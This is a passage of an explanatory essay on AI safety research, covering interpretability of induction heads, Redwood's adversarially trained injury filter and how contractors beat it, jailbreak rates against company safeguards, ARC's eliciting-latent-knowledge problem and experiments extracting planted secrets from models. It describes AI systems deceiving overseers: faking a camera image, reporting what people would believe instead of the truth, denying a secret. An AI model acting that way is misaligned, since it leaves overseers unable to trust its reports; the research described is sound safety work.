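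In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which looked for induction heads in larger models. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, which let GPT-3 pick up a task from a few examples. They measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th.

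Across 34 models, this ability appeared suddenly, early in training. Before a model had seen about 2.5 billion tokens, the gap in loss was under 0.15. By about 5 billion it was roughly 0.4, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. The exception was the one-layer model, which never developed induction heads or learned much from context.

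Olsson and colleagues ran experiments to test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only appear at the same time. They altered the architecture so that a single layer could combine neighbouring tokens, and one-layer models then gained the ability too. They also switched off individual heads, and in small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

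They had no such test for large models, and they described their evidence there as mainly correlational. But they found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the matching word in the other language.

The 2021 account of induction heads was right about the core mechanism, but later work showed that it was too simple about what these heads do in practice. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and work in parallel with the original kind. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also use what came before the repeated token to choose among several earlier occurrences.

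The MLP problem took longer. Anthropic's researchers suspected that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, an arrangement they call "superposition". They tried to undo this with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In 2024 they extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

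In March 2025 Anthropic used related methods to trace circuits in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also took the attention patterns as given, so it did not explain what determines which tokens each attention head attends to, which the 2021 paper had explained for small models.

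The same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, reported negative results. The team had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Training a basic classifier directly on the model's activations was much simpler and worked better. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later in 2025 it shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to whatever methods help with particular safety problems. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists both Anthropic's circuit tracing and DeepMind's negative results among the laboratories' outputs that year.

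These findings are compatible, because a tool can show how a model reached one answer and still be poor at detecting harmful requests. But for safety, developers need a method that works reliably on all prompts, and one that explains a quarter of them falls far short.

### Anthropic's first alignment paper

Three weeks before the circuits paper, Anthropic had published a study of how models behave. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned assistant as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless", and tested simple ways to build one with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The simplest was to put 14 made-up conversations with a well-behaved assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's question. This improved the models' choices on tests of all three qualities, and it reduced the abilities of large models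 hardly at all, though it impaired small ones. The team also compared training a model to imitate good answers with training it to judge which of two answers people prefer. Judging worked much better than imitation where answers range from poor to excellent, as with summaries, but made little difference where they are simply right or wrong. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used such judgements to train an Anthropic assistant, which is broadly how companies still build chatbots, but it raised the concern that these methods might make models aligned only "on the surface".

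### Redwood's injury filter

Training on human preferences improves a model's typical behaviour. Redwood worked on preventing worst-case behaviour, because a future AI system might behave well a million times and then do something irreversible.

Buck Shlegeris described the plan in *Redwood Research's current project* in September 2021. Redwood would take a model that continues fan fiction and stop it from ever describing someone getting hurt, without making the stories noticeably worse. Injury was a suitable stand-in for catastrophe because people can usually recognise an injury but nobody can write an exact rule for one. An early version of the filter let through a story in which the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, followed by "It had the effect that you'd expect."

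Ziegler, Nix and colleagues published the results the following May in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). In their system, a generator read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters, small even then, estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

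They first trained the classifier on about 166,000 snippets that contractors had labelled. Then they attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to its training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples to produce many more. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

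| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to fool the classifier with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier was very reliable on ordinary stories because Ziegler and colleagues set a strict threshold, not because of adversarial training. It rejected any sentence with an estimated injury risk above roughly 0.2%, which also excluded about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly reduced the quality of the stories, because the generator could always propose another sentence. Readers preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A system that has to take one particular action, and can't try again, would not get this reliability without a larger drop in quality.

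Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder, and the attacks that succeeded tended to be milder. In the original classifier's worst sampled failure, a character had lost a hand. In the final classifier's worst, a woman in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which only implies that he has died. But the contractors could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour, and Redwood had hoped that nobody could beat it.

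### Redwood's retraction and its critics

Redwood's first announcement presented this as progress. Nate Thomas then spent about 40 minutes with the attack tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%. Later in 2022 Redwood published a correction, admitting that it had fallen well short of its goal and that the announcement's tone had been too positive, and expressing regret for giving a misleading impression. Daniel Ziegler, the paper's lead author, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

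The correction gave several likely causes. Redwood had told contractors to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they wrote borderline injuries, and the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. The team had also retrained it only once while collecting the last round of attacks. They suspected the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' tricks instead of getting better at spotting injuries. That would be a serious problem in a more capable system, which could learn to pass its developers' tests but still fail elsewhere.

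Redwood's researchers also thought they had chosen the wrong task. A small model may miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. A bigger model would fix that, but researchers would learn little about alignment from it. Redwood worries about catastrophes that require skills such as hacking a data centre. A system capable of that would understand what it was doing, so it might be easier to train it not to do it.

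The critics who complained that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers thought the outcome was predictable. Hundreds of researchers had spent nearly a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, and on one standard test the best classifiers still got fewer than half of the images right after an attacker had made barely visible changes. Redwood took on a harder problem by letting attackers write any text they liked. The critics argued that reading the literature and talking to specialists would have saved time and money.

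Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed, and that researchers are supposed to try things other people expect to fail. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed it badly. He conceded that the team had lost weeks on a later version of the project because it was unfamiliar with earlier work, and should have given that version up after a month or two. A member of the Redwood team added that he had fooled a comparable classifier from Meta by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the special tool to fool Redwood's.

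The critics then clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem, so little disagreement remained. Both sides thought Redwood should have learned more from earlier research. The correction was useful to other researchers, who could otherwise have mistaken a doubling in attack time for a solution.

Filters like Redwood's are now a standard safeguard at the large AI companies, which use them to block help with weapons and other serious harms. They are much better than in 2022 and now stop most people, but a skilled and patient attacker can still get past them. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a new set of classifiers had cut the success rate of automated attacks on one of its models from 86% to 4.4%, while refusing few extra harmless requests. Some participants in a public test still got through. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways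 around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort required had risen about 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

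## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and why did the proposed solutions fail?

Redwood's contractors could label injuries because they recognised them when reading. ARC's first report, published the same month as Anthropic's circuits paper, dealt with failures that people can't recognise, even though the AI has the information that would reveal them. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the still unsolved problem of training a model to report what it knows, including what humans can't check. For every training method ARC considered, its researchers could describe a situation in which the model would learn to say what people would believe instead of what is true.

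### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't understand the machinery well enough to operate it. The AI chooses its actions in three steps:

1. A neural network called the predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
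2. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings.
3. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best rating.

The search may find a plan that keeps thieves out, or one that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which gets the same rating. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a strong enough search could find a plan that fools those too.

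To predict the video correctly, though, the predictor must somehow compute that the camera will be showing a picture, and in that sense it "knows" this. Christiano and colleagues looked for clear cases of knowledge, where part of the model's calculation reliably tracks a fact and the predictions are accurate because of it, but they had no formal definition.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposed adding a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the owner could trust its answers, they could reject any plan that involved tampering, even without understanding how the tampering worked.

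The obvious way to train a reporter is on situations so simple that people are sure of the answer. This could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator computes T(z), the fact as represented in the predictor's internal state z. A human simulator computes H(v), what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video v.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Human label | Direct translator, T(z) | Human simulator, H(v) |
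|---|---|---|---|
| It is, and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief has visibly taken it | No | No | No |
| A thief has taken it, and the camera shows a picture | None, because people can't be sure | No | Yes |
| The same, but a fooled person labels it anyway | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contains only situations like the first two, where both reporters give the right answer, so they have the same loss and training doesn't favour the honest one. If a mistake like the last one gets into the data, training favours the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake.

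### An observed case of copied errors

Language models were already copying human errors in 2021, though they learned them from web text rather than from people's labels. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of its questions about common misconceptions truthfully, against 94% for a person with internet access. But "no comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, against 87% of the person's. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. To rule out odd wording as the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than small ones.

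These results don't show that GPT-3 knew the correct answers. Lin and colleagues recorded only what the models wrote, and pointed out that interpretability research could not yet settle whether a model "really" knows an answer. Even if GPT-3 called the mirror story a superstition when asked directly, that might only be the most likely continuation of a differently worded question. ELK concerns a model that misreports a fact its predictions depend on.

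### The builder and the breaker

ARC tested ideas for training the reporter by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method. A "breaker" then describes a possible world in which that method produces a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question, even though it has the information to answer correctly. The builder can object that this world is impossible or contradicts itself, but not that it is unlikely. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new method.

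The breaker usually assumed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room", with probabilities that link each variable to the ones it depends on. Under this assumption, the direct translator maps between the predictor's variables and the human's.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case because they feared techniques suited to human-level AI might fail soon after AI passed that level, with little warning and no time to develop others. They also thought theory would be quicker, since they could try many methods on paper in the time one experiment takes. The method could add only a little to the computation needed to train the AI, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason to build the unsafe version.

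### Better training data

Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the camera and then labels the result herself. If the camera has a hundred software flaws, she might exploit one that somebody watching the video would overlook. A reporter that imitates this watcher then gets a wrong answer in training. But a reporter could imitate a watcher who checks all hundred flaws. It would match every label the operator can supply and still miss an attack that relies on a property of transistors that humans don't know about.

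AI assistants might close that gap by helping people do science faster, until people's understanding matches the predictor's. ARC assumed that the assistants would be honest and competent, which is far from certain, and still found a counterexample based on the amount of computation required. Gradient descent keeps whatever improves predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. With limited computing power, people might never catch up with the predictor. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that this computing power makes possible, and fail wherever they would.

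ARC's most speculative idea was to skip the science and search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. People would then use that model to label the data. This might match the predictor's knowledge with a similar amount of computation, but the best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might describe the room only as atoms, or in terms with no human equivalent. ARC called this an ontology mismatch. People could then predict the video very well and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is there.

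### Penalties on the human simulator

If data can't separate the two reporters, a developer can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = errors on the questions + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since both reporters make no errors in training, the one with the smaller penalty should win. ARC looked for a penalty that would always be smaller for the direct translator.

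**Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, whereas a translator needs only a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. But that mapping gets longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" may need such a long definition that simulating a person is simpler.

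**Computation time.** A human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. A big enough predictor could again reverse this advantage. If it has 10¹³ variables and most answers depend on a large share of them, looking them up could take longer than imitating a person. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones because it assumes that training never includes a really hard reasoning problem for the simulator. They couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that would make simulation too slow.

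One proposal was to penalize a reporter for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes what the camera will show. A human simulator needs the video, so the penalty should count against it. The breaker imagined a thief who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that stops at the earliest available answer will output "safe".

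**Working with too many predictors.** Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this test to checking a suspect translator of Chinese by playing a recording in Klingon. If the translator produces a fluent translation, they are making it up. A human simulator would be caught in a similar way, because it works with any predictor that produces a video. But it could learn to recognise its own predictor and produce nonsense when attached to any other, and so pass the test.

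Another proposal was to check the reporter's answers for inconsistencies across many situations. If two thefts are nearly identical and the reporter mentions only the one that people can see, something is wrong. The breaker replied that a reporter could learn to give answers that look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues called this argument far from watertight too.

In most of these counterexamples, the penalty for simulating a person stays fixed however capable the AI becomes, while the penalty for translating may keep growing. A penalty that was reliably larger for simulating than for translating would be a large step towards a solution.

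### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need a new one, but it didn't have to solve the problem. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, through 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC would also have paid Holden Karnofsky $15,000, but he sat on its board.

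Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a series of hypothetical thefts, a thief raises a screen showing a picture of the diamond, a little faster each time. Eventually the screen goes up between two camera frames and viewers stop noticing. The human simulator's answer then flips from "stolen" to "safe", though almost nothing in the room has changed. A penalty on sudden flips would favour the translator, unless small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for instance, inserting the word "not" barely alters its state but greatly alters the world it describes, so an honest translator's answers would flip as well.

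Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. True answers should carry more information about the activations than a human simulator's answers. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that gives false answers and encodes the information in details that nobody can check.

Most proposals resembled approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered. In April 2022, Mark Xu wrote that ARC had mostly ruled out a "simple trick". He put the chance of a solution that works in the worst case at perhaps one in three, compared with Christiano's estimate of about 50% in the original report.

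### Does the worst case matter?

Many of the counterexamples look far-fetched. No real neural network is simply a Bayes net, and a breaker who may invent any world can defeat a method that would work on every AI anyone builds. The Alignment Research Center conceded that its cases "may or may not come up in practice". Its researchers answered that a real model, though messier, probably does some of its reasoning in similar ways, and that it would be strange for a method to work in the messy case but fail in the simpler one. They also thought that listing possible failures would help experimenters know what to watch for.

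That is a good reason to study the counterexamples, but it doesn't make them likely. The strategies failed to guarantee an honest reporter, but training on easy questions might still produce one in practice, and ARC found that plausible.

Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different objection. In remarks that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he predicted that an AI's abilities would at some point jump, and that a reporter that had learned to read its old concepts would be unable to interpret the new ones. A reporter capable enough to keep up would itself need to be aligned.

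### From reporters to explanations

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to be much closer by the end of 2022 to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is so difficult. They found neither a solution nor a conclusive counterexample, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed its approach. In late 2022 it released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about a problem it called central to its work on ELK.

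Mathematicians can often explain why something should be true without proving it. For example, they have long expected infinitely many pairs of primes to differ by two, as 11 and 13 do, because of a rough estimate. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)², and the sum of these probabilities over all n is infinite.

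ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments and a way to find them automatically for a neural network as it trains. In the vault, the system would have the explanation that the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a new plan made a diamond appear on camera for a different reason, that explanation would no longer fit and the system would raise an alarm, without anyone having to translate the predictor's concepts.

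David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very sceptical of this plan. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to treat that pattern as a brute fact. But if "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" also counts as a brute fact, the explanation can't reveal deception, and Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts should count. He also worried about explanations that refer to goals, because "a competent AI is trying to make the camera show a diamond" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond and of one that fakes the picture.

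In 2026, Christiano answered the point about brute facts. ARC now plans to take only simple facts about the training data as given and to explain everything the network computes from them. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would not count as one of these simple facts. ARC has not yet tested this plan, because it must first learn to explain networks in purely computational settings.

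By then he was back at ARC as executive director, after working on AI evaluation for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes two bets. One is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he puts at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. These goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data. He thinks the work is justified because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

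Christiano's 50% in 2021 was the chance that a worst-case solution exists. The new 10% is the chance that one small organisation succeeds with a particular plan in time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that he has lost most of his earlier confidence. His attention is also divided, since he still advises the government and has been appointed to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company he left in 2021.

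### Models with planted secrets

Other researchers have tried extracting hidden facts from real models. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of a small Google model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data, so each model had to infer it. Asking directly never worked. The researchers then used the "logit lens", which shows what word a middle layer of the network would predict if it were the last layer. In ten attempts per model, the top prediction was right at least once for 35% of the models, and one of the top five was right at least once for 75%. But another language model that only read the hints got 95%.

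Later that year the same group tried less obvious secrets. In one setting of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), the model tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. In the best method, which needed no access to the model's internals, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence. This let a smaller model identify the secret more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings.

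Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less, partly because a model can refuse a question without using its secret. An earlier draft overstated how well these methods found secret words, because Cywiński and colleagues had left ordinary conversation out of the training data, which biased the models' activations towards the secret. They corrected the results.

These experiments are easier than ELK because the researchers chose the secrets, so they can check whether "gold" is the right word. If an AI has fooled a camera using physics that nobody understands, people can't tell whether the model has completed the sentence with the truth or with what they would have believed anyway.
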